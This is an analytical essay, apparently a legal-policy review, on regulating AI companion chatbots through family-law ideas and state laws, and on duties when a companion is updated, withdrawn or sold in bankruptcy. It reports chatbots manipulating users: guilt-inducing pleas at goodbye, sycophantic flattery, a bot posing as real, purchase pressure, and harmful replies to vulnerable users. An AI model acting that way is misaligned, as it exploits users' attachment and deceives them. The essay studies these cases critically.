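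A talking robot that a parent buys to help a child with reading may also record the rest of the household, and child-protection officials could seek the recordings. The robot might also reveal a teenager's sexual orientation to her parents before she is ready to tell them. Poor families and families of colour have more to fear from official attention. One study Huntington cites found that 53% of Black children in the United States go through a child-welfare investigation, compared with 37.5% of all children.

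Chatbot records make emotional abuse easier to prove, but a law requiring companies to keep every conversation as evidence would also create an archive for the police. It would be safer to give users a right to obtain their own conversations and decide whether to show them to a court.

### Licences for therapy chatbots

States require foster parents to have a licence and therapists to have professional qualifications. Huntington wants similar checks for chatbots marketed as therapy. Before selling one, a company would have to show evidence that its method works and prevent the chatbot from engaging in romantic or sexual conversation. No such checks existed when she wrote her manuscript. Utah has since required safeguards for mental health chatbots, including oversight by licensed professionals (ITIF, *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation*, 2025).

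This proposal is based on a distinction between friends and professionals. Nobody needs a licence to comfort a friend, but someone who presents herself as an expert and charges for treatment does. Huntington groups therapy chatbots with the professionals: "Therapy bots are not friends, they are therapists." This is one of her more convincing comparisons, because a company that advertises expertise invites people to depend on it.

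A licence would need to require new tests after significant changes, as well as a check before launch, because a chatbot's safeguards, unlike a human therapist's training, can disappear overnight. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, worked with a developer on a chatbot called Tessa, which gave only expert-approved answers. After the developer upgraded the software, Tessa began giving unapproved answers and advised a person with an eating disorder to restrict calories.

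Licensing also misses people who seek comfort from general assistants. Huntington says in her interview that people tell Siri or ChatGPT they are lonely, and that those conversations can go badly wrong. A rule based on how a chatbot is marketed would not cover the father who gradually came to confide in ChatGPT about his son's illness. But extending the rule to every chatbot that consoles people might stop assistants from offering ordinary kindness.

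### Friends and poor families

Family law largely does not regulate friendship. A court will not order someone to return a friend's calls, for example. In the Elon survey, far more companion users thought of their chatbot as a friend than used one for romantic chat, so companions may have most in common with a relationship that family law barely regulates. Knox and colleagues define AI companionship more broadly, as bonds resembling those with relatives, friends and romantic partners.

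Huntington replies that she is borrowing ideas, so she doesn't need an exact match. She adds that family law has expanded before. Protection against domestic violence originally covered only spouses, but legislatures later extended it to couples who live together or are dating.

That history shows that legislators can extend protection to new relationships, but not that they should do so here. A better answer is that the reasons for not regulating friendships do not apply to a provider. Friends are usually roughly equal and neither pays the other, whereas the company behind a companion chatbot has far more control than its customer and earns money from the connection. But an argument based on control and payment resembles consumer law, and Huntington herself notes that European consumer law already recognises the imbalance between companies and individuals. Family law mainly adds an understanding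 of how attachment worsens that imbalance over time.

A more troubling objection is that, under family law, officials trying to protect children have often treated poverty as neglect and removed children unnecessarily, disproportionately harming Black and Native American families. Huntington accepts this criticism but thinks it matters less here because the rules would restrict technology companies rather than families.

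Huntington is right about a rule that bans chatbots from pleading when users say goodbye, since it requires nothing of the user's family. Other rules could still affect poor households. Strict licensing might take a cheap therapy chatbot away from someone who cannot afford a therapist. Weak licensing might let public services give poor children a chatbot while richer children continue to see a person. Huntington wants regulators to consider the second danger, though she leaves open whether the government should encourage a service that is probably second-rate but better than nothing.

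### The companion as a person

Huntington also asks in her manuscript whether the law should classify a companion as a person, a product or a service. She answers that users experience it as a person and that "arguably, the law should treat it as such". She mentions a restraining order against an AI companion as one consequence.

A literal restraining order against a chatbot would reintroduce the idea that the chatbot is a person, which the argument does not need. Courts enforce restraining orders by punishing anyone who disobeys them, and they cannot punish a chatbot. The order would have to bind the company, which a court can already order to change its product. Treating the chatbot as a separate person might even help the company by letting it blame the chatbot for the abuse.

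On a more modest reading, courts should take account of how the user experienced the companion. A jury deciding whether a cruel message caused serious distress could consider that the message seemed to the user to come from a partner. This requires a finding only about the user. Huntington's later interview supports this reading, since she says she resists treating chatbots as people and describes users as in a relationship "with a tech company".

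The question of personhood is harder to avoid if companions acquire family rights. Kaarthika Thakker, a law student, asks why users should not have the confidentiality that spouses enjoy, and notes that spouses can also make medical decisions for each other. A legislature could protect what users say without treating the chatbot as a person, by restricting what the company may disclose. A right to make decisions for someone else does raise the question, because whoever makes them should be answerable for the result. Marriage would go further. Cheong (2026), in *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, asks whether society should honour a person's choice to marry a machine, which would give the machine a legal status that Ana's claim does not require.

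### New questions for families

In *The Impact of AI Companions on Family Law* (2026), Huntington considers the questions that companions raise for families themselves. The duties involved fall mostly on parents and care homes, although a provider's promises could affect them.

Parents must give their children a minimum degree of care, which includes supervising young ones. In a manuscript, Huntington imagines a parent who leaves a small child for hours with a companion chatbot that has a camera. A court might reasonably find this to be neglect, because a chatbot that detects smoke can call for help but cannot carry a toddler out of the house. If the company had advertised the product as a babysitter, it might also have undertaken a duty in negligence to protect the child.

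Children may also tell a chatbot about abuse. A licensed therapist would have to report it to the authorities, but technology companies had no such duty when Huntington wrote her manuscript. She describes a 2018 BBC test in which someone posing as a 12-year-old told the app Woebot about being sexually abused. It expressed sympathy and then praised the child for caring about connection. Woebot later restricted its use to adults. A reporting duty could rescue some children, but it could also send investigators to more families because a program misinterpreted a conversation.

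Nursing homes may use robots for physical care and virtual companions for company. New York State already gives older people a talking device called ElliQ for free. The legal question for nursing homes is whether such devices help them meet the minimum standards of care. A companion can make a resident's day better by entertaining her between staff visits, but evidence that chatbots temporarily relieve loneliness does not justify replacing staff. A resident with dementia may also not remember that she is talking to software.

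A health care proxy makes medical decisions for someone who can no longer make them. Huntington describes a chatbot that learns a patient's wishes and later expresses them in her voice, in effect a spoken version of a written directive. Relatives might follow it more readily than a form, because research suggests that people are more likely to do what a chatbot asks when its voice is familiar. The familiar voice would also make the chatbot's mistakes more persuasive.

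Making the companion itself the proxy would give it much more power, and lawmakers would first have to change the rules to allow it. Suppose they did, and Ana chose the companion she had talked to every day. When the company replaced the model, a persona she had never met would become responsible for decisions about her treatment, and she might be too ill to appoint anyone else.

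## What state companion chatbot laws require

State legislatures have already enacted some of the rules Huntington wants, mostly to protect users under 18. Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 1, 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026): California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. California and New York then each passed a second, stricter law. The total was still twelve on October 28, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, and most legislatures do not meet again until 2027.

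Other counts differ because they cover different laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) includes chatbot laws passed in 2025 in Utah, Maine and New Hampshire, which the list of twelve omits. Laws in California, New York and Hawaii were in force by September, and Tobey and colleagues expect the other nine to take effect in 2027. Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* gives an earlier date for Connecticut, October 1, 2026.

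### Which chatbots the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, regardless of the company's intentions. It covers an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), or HB 2225, leaves out social needs and requires only that a human-like system be able to sustain a relationship.

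The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) instead covers systems designed to simulate a lasting friendship or romance by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. New York's 2025 law has a similar definition. Ana's companion would probably meet every part of Oregon's definition. The father who confided in ChatGPT about his son's illness found that it can sustain a relationship, but OpenAI could argue that it did not design ChatGPT to simulate one.

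These definitions all use "relationship" to describe something the software does or simulates, so a court can apply them without deciding whether a chatbot can really be someone's friend.

A general assistant could be a companion chatbot under California's law but not under New York's 2025 law, because the exemptions differ. New York exempts a system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could rely on its own marketing to claim that exemption, even if many people confide in ChatGPT. California exempts only a bot "used only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, so a provider loses the exemption once people use its assistant for company.

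New York's second law, the State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), closes that gap for children. It covers almost any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation. An assistant for research or technical help is exempt only if the company offers it solely for that purpose and it cannot respond on other topics, so ChatGPT would not be exempt.

Washington's law is also strict, since a customer service bot can lose its exemption if it sustains a relationship with the user and produces messages likely to stir the user's emotions. The Senate's version of the bill, *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 5984* (Washington State Legislature, 2026), expressly excluded underlying general-purpose models unless a company offered them as companions or they behaved like companions, but the enacted law has no such clause. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that a company using a chatbot to build brand loyalty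 could easily be regulated as a companion provider.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of AB 1988 recommended that the state adopt New York's definition. SB 1119, the state's second companion law, kept California's existing definition. California's two-year legislative session has ended, so any bill that did not pass will have to be reintroduced in 2027.

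Colorado's HB26-1263 covers a much wider category, public services that simulate human conversation, but exempts some of them. Two exemptions refer to whether a service simulates emotional companionship. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft that the attorney general proposed in August, would have officials consider whether users can give the chatbot a name, avatar or backstory, whether it remembers them, and whether the company "failed to address sycophantic behavior", or a tendency to flatter and agree. This last factor would apply even if nobody had chosen to make the chatbot flattering.

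### What a companion may not say to a child

Most of the twelve laws concern crises, sexual content and honesty about AI, which a legislature could regulate without any theory of relationships. Fewer provisions address how a companion may use a child's attachment. California's SB 243 had no such provisions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (April 2026). The state added them in September through SB 1119 (text in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026), called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

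| Conduct towards a minor | Oregon SB 1546 | Washington HB 2225 | California SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | Simulating the companion's dependence on the user | Promoting exclusive reliance on the companion | Encouraging reliance for emotional support |
| Pleas when the user leaves | Loneliness, distress, or appeals to guilt and sympathy | Simulated loneliness, distress, guilt or abandonment | Discouraging breaks |
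| Isolation | No separate ban | Promoting isolation, or secrecy from parents | Discouraging a child from telling adults about health or safety concerns |
| Purchases | No separate ban | Spending presented as necessary to keep the relationship | The same |

The states mean different things by emotional dependence. Oregon forbids a companion to "simulate emotional dependence on the user", which means the chatbot may not pretend to need the child. Washington and California address the child's dependence on the chatbot. Colorado's law, as Tobey and colleagues quote it, refers to a response that "simulates emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports", but it doesn't make clear whose dependence it means. The draft rules cover both kinds by listing expressions of loneliness as well as claims that only the chatbot can understand the child.

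Oregon's ban may also have a loophole, because it appears in a list of statements that might make a reasonable person think they were talking to a human. A provider could argue that "I'm only software, but I need you" is allowed because it would mislead nobody.

When a minor wants to stop talking or delete an account, an Oregon provider must take reasonable measures to keep the companion from sending unsolicited messages of loneliness or trying to "arouse guilt or sympathy in the user". That describes the needy reply that De Freitas and colleagues tested, which users disliked, but probably not the more effective hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say. Washington's separate clause against statements that discourage breaks might cover the hint.

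Washington's ban on isolation covers outputs "designed to promote isolation from family or friends" and exclusive reliance on the companion. It addresses a concern similar to the one behind coercive control laws, but does not require proof of a pattern of domination. A claimant may still struggle to prove that a message was "designed" to isolate if nobody instructed the model to produce it. Colorado's draft rules avoid this difficulty by focusing on whether the company tested its safeguards against messages that encourage a child to withdraw from parents or other trusted adults.

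Washington and California also ban requests for gifts, in-app purchases or other spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". A company may still charge a teenager for a subscription and state the price, but it may not have the companion tell her that they will lose each other unless she pays. The ban is close to the narrow form of loyalty that Richards and Hartzog describe, since it forbids one use of attachment without deciding what is best for the user. Washington's enacted law kept all eight relationship clauses from the Senate bill, including this one.

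New York's second law goes further than any of these and comes close to banning chatbot companionship for minors. It bars companies from providing minors with twelve "unsafe AI companion features", including messages that state or imply a personal relationship with the user. The list also covers flattery, unprompted questions about feelings, and anything the chatbot presents as its "personal opinions or emotional appeals".

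*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, as saying it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Her criticism is fair, since a homework assistant that tells a 15-year-old it likes her second paragraph best has arguably expressed an opinion and flattered her.

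### Memory and time limits

SB 1119 regulates features that make users attached but that bans on particular messages don't cover, such as a companion's memory and the messages it sends while users are away. From July 1, 2027, companies that admit children must turn off push notifications and memory between conversations by default. They must also limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day. A parent can change these settings, and the rules on memory are somewhat looser for users aged 16 and 17.

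New York prohibits a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or personal matters that it learned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. For example, a companion could not ask a girl on Tuesday about a quarrel she described on Monday. Read literally, the rule would also stop it from considering suicidal thoughts she mentioned on Monday. California's memory restriction avoids this problem by exempting information necessary for the child's safety. New York's attorney general can issue regulations, and it would be sensible to address this problem first.

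### What counts as doing enough

Oregon, Washington, California and Colorado generally require companies to take "reasonable measures" to prevent the forbidden messages. A single forbidden message does not necessarily break the law, because even a careful company cannot predict everything a language model will write. Liability depends on whether the company took adequate precautions, much as in negligence, except that a public official enforcing the law does not have to show that anyone was harmed.

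Colorado's draft rules give the most detail on what counts as adequate precautions. Officials would consider whether the company tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors, and whether those safeguards still worked after a model update. They would also consider how the company monitored conversations, handled users' reports and fixed problems. A company could meet part of this standard by repeating the test De Freitas and colleagues ran, with another model playing a child who says goodbye. Tobey and colleagues expect the final rules to influence other states, which have no comparable guidance.

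Connecticut has a different test, which Tobey and colleagues explain bars a company from offering a companion to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. The company's effort matters less under this test, because it concerns what the product can foreseeably do. Connecticut uses foreseeability to decide whether a company may offer the product to minors at all, whereas negligence law uses it to help decide whether a company should have prevented an injury. If the listed interactions included the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded, a company would find it hard to call them unforeseeable. A strict reading could bar a chatbot that produces a listed interaction once in ten thousand conversations, since it is still capable of doing so.

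California nearly adopted a similar test. AB 1064 would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of specified harms. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes the bill as complementary to SB 243. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025 because he feared it could amount to a total ban for minors. Arizona's HB 2311, another chatbot bill, was also vetoed. The California law that Newsom signed a year later relies on reasonable measures, risk assessments and audits. Successive versions of that bill, collected by CalMatters (2026), show that legislators removed a broader duty to avoid unreasonable risks to minors.

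SB 1119's audit requirement will not initially cover many of the companies that specialise in companionship. Larger companies need an independent child safety audit by 2029, but those with gross revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. OpenAI would probably have to meet the 2029 deadline. Character.AI, which sold about $2.5 million of advertising a month before its bankruptcy, was far below the threshold, although a new owner's revenue might change that. Small companies must still meet their other duties under the law.

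California's timetable also appears to leave children with less protection under the companion laws for six months than they had before. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, including reminders every three hours and safeguards against sexual images. California laws normally take effect on January 1, but most of the replacement duties do not begin until July 1, 2027.

### Notices and crisis protocols

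All twelve states require companies to disclose that users are talking to AI and to maintain a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm. California and Oregon require the general notice only if a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human. Washington requires a notice at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours after that, or every hour for minors. It also requires companies to try to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. Crisis protocols usually involve referring the user to a helpline. Oregon requires further intervention, based on clinical best practice, if the user continues to express suicidal thoughts. When SB 1119's rules for children take effect, a company that identifies a credible and imminent threat must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or make it easy for the child to contact a helpline directly.

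A crisis protocol can help users whatever they believe about the chatbot, while a notice that it is not human mainly helps those who are mistaken or unsure. Thongbue Wongbandue was one of them, and these rules address much of what went wrong in his conversations with Meta's chatbot "Big sis Billie". Washington's law would have required Meta to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from saying she was real. The notice in his chat scrolled off the screen, and Colorado's draft rules would require a notice that stays visible throughout the conversation, though for adults they would also accept one shown once a day and every three hours.

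Ana already knows that her companion is software, so she has no mistaken belief for a disclosure notice to correct. The companion can give the notice and then say it will be lonely without her, and this plea can still persuade her to stay.

The notices are also poorly timed. Ana talks for two hours a day, so she would see Washington's opening notice but not the one due after three hours, and neither would the average Character.AI user. A company could delay the later notice further by treating each pause as the start of a new conversation. Colorado's draft would prevent this by counting exchanges as continuous despite temporary pauses, even if the user moves between chats or characters.

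Over a longer period, notices might still counter the growing belief in AI consciousness that Kirk and colleagues measured among users of warmer chatbots. But a user could accept that her companion is not human and still believe that it is conscious or has feelings. SB 1119 deals with this more directly by requiring reasonable measures against telling children that the chatbot is sentient, conscious or capable of emotion. Colorado's draft rules on spoken notices for minors would also, usefully, have officials consider whether the company had tested if users understood the notice and if it supported safer decisions. A company that ran that test on users like Ana might find that its notice made no difference.

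### Who can enforce the laws

States differ considerably in who can enforce these bans. A ban does little for a user if only an official can enforce it and that official has larger cases to pursue.

| Law | Who may sue | What they may recover or impose |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Anyone a violation injures | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; an injunction; legal costs |
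| California SB 1119 | Public prosecutors | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one |
| California SB 1119 | A harmed child, or a parent on the child's behalf | Actual damages, an injunction and legal costs |
| New York's second law | The attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation, repayment of money, surrender of profits and destruction of unlawfully obtained data |
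| Oregon SB 1546 | Anyone who loses money or suffers another injury | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; an injunction; possibly legal costs |
| Washington HB 2225 | The attorney general or an injured person | For an injured person: actual damages, which a court may triple within a cap of $25,000, and an injunction |

Colorado's HB26-1263 relies on the attorney general for enforcement. As introduced, the bill (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) made each violation a deceptive trade practice with a civil penalty of $1,000.

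Fixed damages make it worthwhile to sue over small losses. Suppose a 16-year-old in Oregon pays $20 to renew a subscription because her companion chatbot made her feel guilty about leaving. She can seek $1,000 if she proves that the company failed to take reasonable measures. The law allows $1,000 for each violation, so a dozen guilt-inducing messages could cost the company $12,000. The company would argue that failing to install one safeguard is a single violation, regardless of how many messages resulted.

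Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* lists the remedies as actual damages, an injunction and possibly triple damages. LexBlog notes that Washington sets no fixed sum for damages. The state's Consumer Protection Act lets private claimants sue only for injury to their business or property, so a teenager could claim the price of a purchase but not compensation for grief.

California's SB 1119 makes it hard for children to recover small losses. A child who claims financial harm must have lost more than $1,000, and one who claims emotional harm must show serious emotional distress. A 16-year-old who bought Ana's $300 plan after the same sales pitch could not recover the money under this law unless she had also suffered some other serious harm. A public prosecutor could seek a penalty for the same conduct, but it would go to the state or the prosecutor's office. The child might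 have to rely on older consumer law to get her money back.

### What adults get

None of the relationship bans described here was written for adults, who mostly get a notice, a crisis protocol and, in some states, protection from chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. Washington also requires reasonable measures to keep chatbots from claiming to be human, whatever the user's age.

The age limit does not match the evidence very well. Washington's legislators wrote that companions can influence the feelings and behaviour of users in general, but mentioned emotional dependency only as a risk to minors. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found signs of dependence among adults. There are good reasons to restrict adults less, since they can choose a romantic or even a jealous companion for themselves, but they do not usually choose to have it beg for money when they say goodnight.

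Age checks could unintentionally extend some of the protection to adults. New York requires companies to establish that a user is an adult before offering that user any of the twelve features. California lets companies either determine each user's age or apply the child protections in SB 1119 to everyone. Some adults will therefore use the children's version, either because the company chooses not to check ages or because they refuse to be checked. Adults who want a romantic companion might resent this, but others might prefer a chatbot that doesn't pressure them to stay in a conversation.

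### Ana in California and Washington

If Ana lives in California, her companion is clearly a companion chatbot under SB 243, but her provider may have complied with every duty it owed her. It doesn't have to tell her that the chatbot is artificial unless a reasonable person would be misled, and she never was. She said nothing about suicide, so the crisis protocol was irrelevant. To claim damages, she would have to show that a violation injured her. She could then claim at least $1,000 per violation, more than three times what she paid.

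SB 1119 might help Ana if the sale took place after July 1, 2027, and the provider had chosen to apply the child protections to everyone. The provider would then have to take reasonable measures to stop her companion from telling her that she must buy a plan to keep the relationship. Ana could not sue for a breach, because only a child, or a parent acting for one, has that right. Only prosecutors could enforce the protection for her, but the civil penalties depend on the number of affected children.

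Washington's HB 2225, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, bans conduct that closely matches her experience. A chatbot may not simulate loneliness when a user tries to end a conversation or ask for money as a way to keep the relationship, but both bans protect only minors. Her lawyers would have to rely on the general rule for all users, which requires reasonable measures against any output that "refutes or conflicts with" the notice that the chatbot is not human. They could argue that simulated loneliness conflicts with that notice because only a human can be lonely.

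A court would probably reject that argument, because a dog can be lonely and a character in a story can say it is lonely without claiming to be a person. Legislators also dealt with loneliness expressly in the section on minors, which they would have had little need to do if the general rule already covered it. If Ana were 17, she could ask for her $300 back and perhaps as much as $900, but because she is 58, she gets only a notice at the beginning of the conversation.

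She can still rely on the older law. SB 243 and SB 1119 both preserve duties under other laws, and Washington's Consumer Protection Act already prohibited deceptive sales before HB 2225. Her provider would argue that legislators considered this kind of sales pitch and chose to protect only children from it. Her lawyers could reply that legislators don't approve the conduct towards everyone else by dealing with children first. They could also use the statutes as evidence of foreseeability, since a company that has to stop its chatbot from making these pitches to a 17-year-old can hardly claim not to know their effects.

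## Duties when a companion is changed or withdrawn

State companion laws mostly regulate what a chatbot writes while the service is running. When Ana's provider replaced the model, her companion's persona disappeared. The provider had now hurt her twice, this time without sending any forbidden message.

### Friends, shops and doctors

The law lets a friend end contact without giving a reason. A shop may drop a product or close, provided it delivers or refunds what customers have already paid for. Doctors have less freedom. An American doctor who wants to stop treating a patient generally has to give enough notice for the patient to find someone else, and one who leaves a patient in need of treatment may be liable for abandonment. The American Psychological Association's ethics code asks therapists to prepare clients for the end of therapy and to suggest other help where appropriate, although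 therapists may stop at once if a client threatens them.

These duties protect the patient during the gap between one doctor and the next, but do not oblige a doctor to continue for ever. A user who is suicidal on the night a service closes is in a similar gap, but Ana is not, because nobody was treating her for anything. A new doctor can also read the old notes and continue the treatment, whereas no other company can supply Ana's companion. Notice would mainly give her time to save her conversations and say goodbye.

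Comparing the company to a friend makes it look better than it should. A friend who leaves also gives up the friendship, and Ana could ask her why she left, whereas the company gave up nothing and kept the $300. Legally, the company is most like the shop, although it told Ana that they would never lose each other, which few shops do.

### Replika after the 2023 update

When Replika's owner, Luka, removed erotic conversation in February 2023, users' companions kept their names and histories. Lange (2026) recounts in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that users nevertheless described them as "cold", "distant" and "a different person". He also cites a study of Reddit posts in which users treated the missing features as part of who the companion was and called the change a betrayal.

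De Freitas and colleagues used the update as a natural experiment. They found that it made customers feel their companion no longer had the same identity, and that this feeling predicted mourning and a lower opinion of the new version than of the original. Follow-up experiments supported the link. Users also reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and mourned its loss more than the loss of various other products.

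This is good evidence that an update can feel like a bereavement to someone who knows she is using an app. It is weaker evidence of injury, because reports of mourning do not show how long the grief lasted or whether it disabled anyone. The finding about identity is probably the most useful for a provider planning an update. Keeping the name, avatar and chat history will not reassure users if the companion's manner has changed.

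### The power to rewrite a companion

Lange, the philosopher who proposed four fiduciary duties for the makers of AI assistants, has a separate argument about changes like this one. It has four premises:

1. A provider can rewrite how a companion behaves, and does so from outside the conversation, where the user cannot hold it to account.
2. The provider designs the companion so that users expect what they would expect of a friend or partner, such as commitment.
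3. Anyone who deliberately leads others to form expectations, knowing that they will rely on them, takes on obligations regarding those expectations.
4. Creating expectations that the arrangement cannot meet is a further wrong, even if whoever does so fulfils those obligations.

Lange concludes that designing such a companion is wrong unless something weightier justifies it. He makes no claim about what the chatbot is.

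He calls the power in the first premise "unilateral relationship revision power". No outsider has this power over an ordinary friendship. Parents who hire a nanny can set her hours and dismiss her, but if they dislike her temperament they have to find another nanny. A provider can set a companion's temperament, change it overnight, or put a different model in its place while the conversation appears to continue. The user can complain to the companion, but it was the provider that made the change.

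Lange compares this with *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides below a balcony and gives Christian the words to woo Roxane. Lange argues that even if Roxane knew about the arrangement, she could not hold Christian to words that were not his, and speaking to Christian would not reach Cyrano. Similarly, a user thinks of herself as confiding in the companion, but the company decides what happens to what she tells it. This separation between companion and company also prevents reconciliation, because a friend who has behaved badly can apologise and earn back trust, whereas reversing an update is only another product decision by the company.

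To support the third premise, he imagines a financial firm that scripts its advisers' every conversation to win clients' confidence. The firm cannot later excuse itself by telling a client that she chose to trust it and that nobody promised her anything. Like Marks, he thinks a disclaimer in the contract would not help the firm. This argument resembles the one about cultivated reliance and is convincing for the same reasons.

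The fourth premise is harder to accept. Suppose the firm pays fair compensation and gives notice of every change, but keeps the right to reassign advisers. Lange thinks something objectionable remains. Yet a primary school encourages small children to trust their teacher and then gives them a different one in September, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs them. Lange could reply that the teacher can explain and say goodbye, which a replaced persona cannot. That is true, but it suggests the wrong lies mostly in how the attachment ends, which a company can change.

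Lange also considers the objection that users know they are talking to software. He answers that the design produces the expectations whatever users believe about the machine. This answer is more convincing for some expectations than for others. A companion that remembers Ana's troubles may well lead her to expect kindness, but she has no particular reason to expect it to stay the same, since every other app on her phone has changed several times. The company gave her such a reason when its product told her that the two of them need never lose each other.

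Novelists and game developers also control characters that people love. Lange distinguishes companion chatbots from these characters because a companion invites sustained, two-way engagement and encourages the expectations of a personal relationship. He would apply his argument, with less force, to a general assistant whose maker foresees that people will use it as a companion and lets them.

A more practical objection is that the power that lets a provider change a companion also lets it repair one. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model began to flatter users and endorse harmful ideas. The company withdrew the update within days, also unilaterally. On Lange's account, his criticism does not apply to a companion that runs on the user's own computer and under her control, but nobody else can correct that companion when it goes wrong. His argument is therefore a better reason to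 restrict how providers use the power than to take it away from them, and his own proposals mostly restrict its use. Under them, a provider should not let a companion promise "I'll always be here for you" unless the provider is prepared to honor the promise. It should also consider independent review of updates that affect established users, and give those users notice and a period in which to opt out.

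### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, on the day it launched GPT-5, without warning the people who had grown attached to it. After users complained, it restored the model to paying users within days, and its chief executive promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal. On January 29, 2026, the company announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but given ChatGPT's size, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

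Two weeks' notice is short for a companion someone has talked to for a year, but it is long enough to save conversations, and it shows that notice was feasible the first time. A right to keep GPT-4o would have been much harder to justify than a right to notice. The Raines' lawsuit concerns this model, and critics say the agreeable manner that some users missed encouraged others to depend on it. A provider that has good reason to think a model is dangerous cannot have a duty to keep supplying it.

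### Cutting off users under 18

Character.AI faced that conflict in October 2025, when it announced that people under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day, and lower that limit over the following weeks. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company's description of these steps as "more conservative than our peers".

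The measure protected children from conversations like Sewell Setzer's by taking away characters that some of them confided in. Doctors face a similar problem when a patient has become dependent on a drug, and they often reduce the dose gradually. But ending access to the characters gradually prolongs children's exposure to them. If the company believed the conversations were unsafe for a 14-year-old, it had to justify allowing them for another four weeks.

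Four weeks seems defensible for a child who mainly wrote adventure stories with a wizard. For a child in a romantic exchange who had mentioned suicide, the company should have stopped the romance immediately and connected the child with a person or a crisis service. A single timetable is cheaper, but it gives some children too much time and others too little.

A later owner had no obligation to keep the ban. The Illinois Attorney General reported that the states were concerned that the restrictions were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them.

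### Character.AI's bankruptcy

The states raised this because the whole platform was for sale. Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts or sells its assets. It listed assets and liabilities between $50 million and $100 million, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*. The company also offered users grief resources, which suggests it expected some of them to mourn.

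Character.ai attracted few buyers at first. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, reports that the company's banker blamed lawsuits and regulation. Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license some of the technology, but the deal did not include the app or the chats.

On October 14, 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions for any buyer of the app or its data. As Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, explains, these included:

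- effective age checks;
- removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers;
- no training of models on chats beyond what users had agreed to;
- advertising opt-outs that apply to a user's whole account.

In *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, Rijo (2026) found that the standard contract the company prepared for buyers in November contained none of the nine user data conditions. Any such protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as the judge's order approving the sale.

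The first bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was formed on November 13 and chosen the next day with a $10 million offer. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge allowed the bid to open the auction only if the company named the backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Without that condition, users would have had no way to find out who was about to control their companions.

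Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction for Character.ai's app and ongoing business and has undertaken to keep the platform running, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026). The price is $24.7 million in cash plus other consideration, for a total of more than $32 million. Immersive Holdings is the backup bidder if the deal fails. Judge Brendan Shannon is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8, and Character.ai hopes to complete it around December 31.

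### Who owes duties after a sale

A buyer in bankruptcy usually wants the business without its liabilities. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reproduces a court notice of a proposed sale "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. Someone the old company injured would then normally have to seek money from what remains of it, alongside its other creditors.

The new owner still has its own duties from the day it takes over. The state companion laws apply to whoever operates the chatbot. On the reasoning in *Garcia*, the new owner would also owe users a duty of care, even though somebody else built the app. It knows from the start that users are attached, because their attachment is a large part of what it is paying for.

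Promises to users are more likely to be lost when a provider goes bankrupt. A lifetime subscription binds the company that sold it, but a buyer in bankruptcy can often choose which contracts to take over. If the buyer of Ana's provider declined hers, she would have only a refund claim against a company with little money. American bankruptcy law gives some consumers who paid in advance a limited priority over ordinary creditors, so she might recover something.

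### What happens to the conversations

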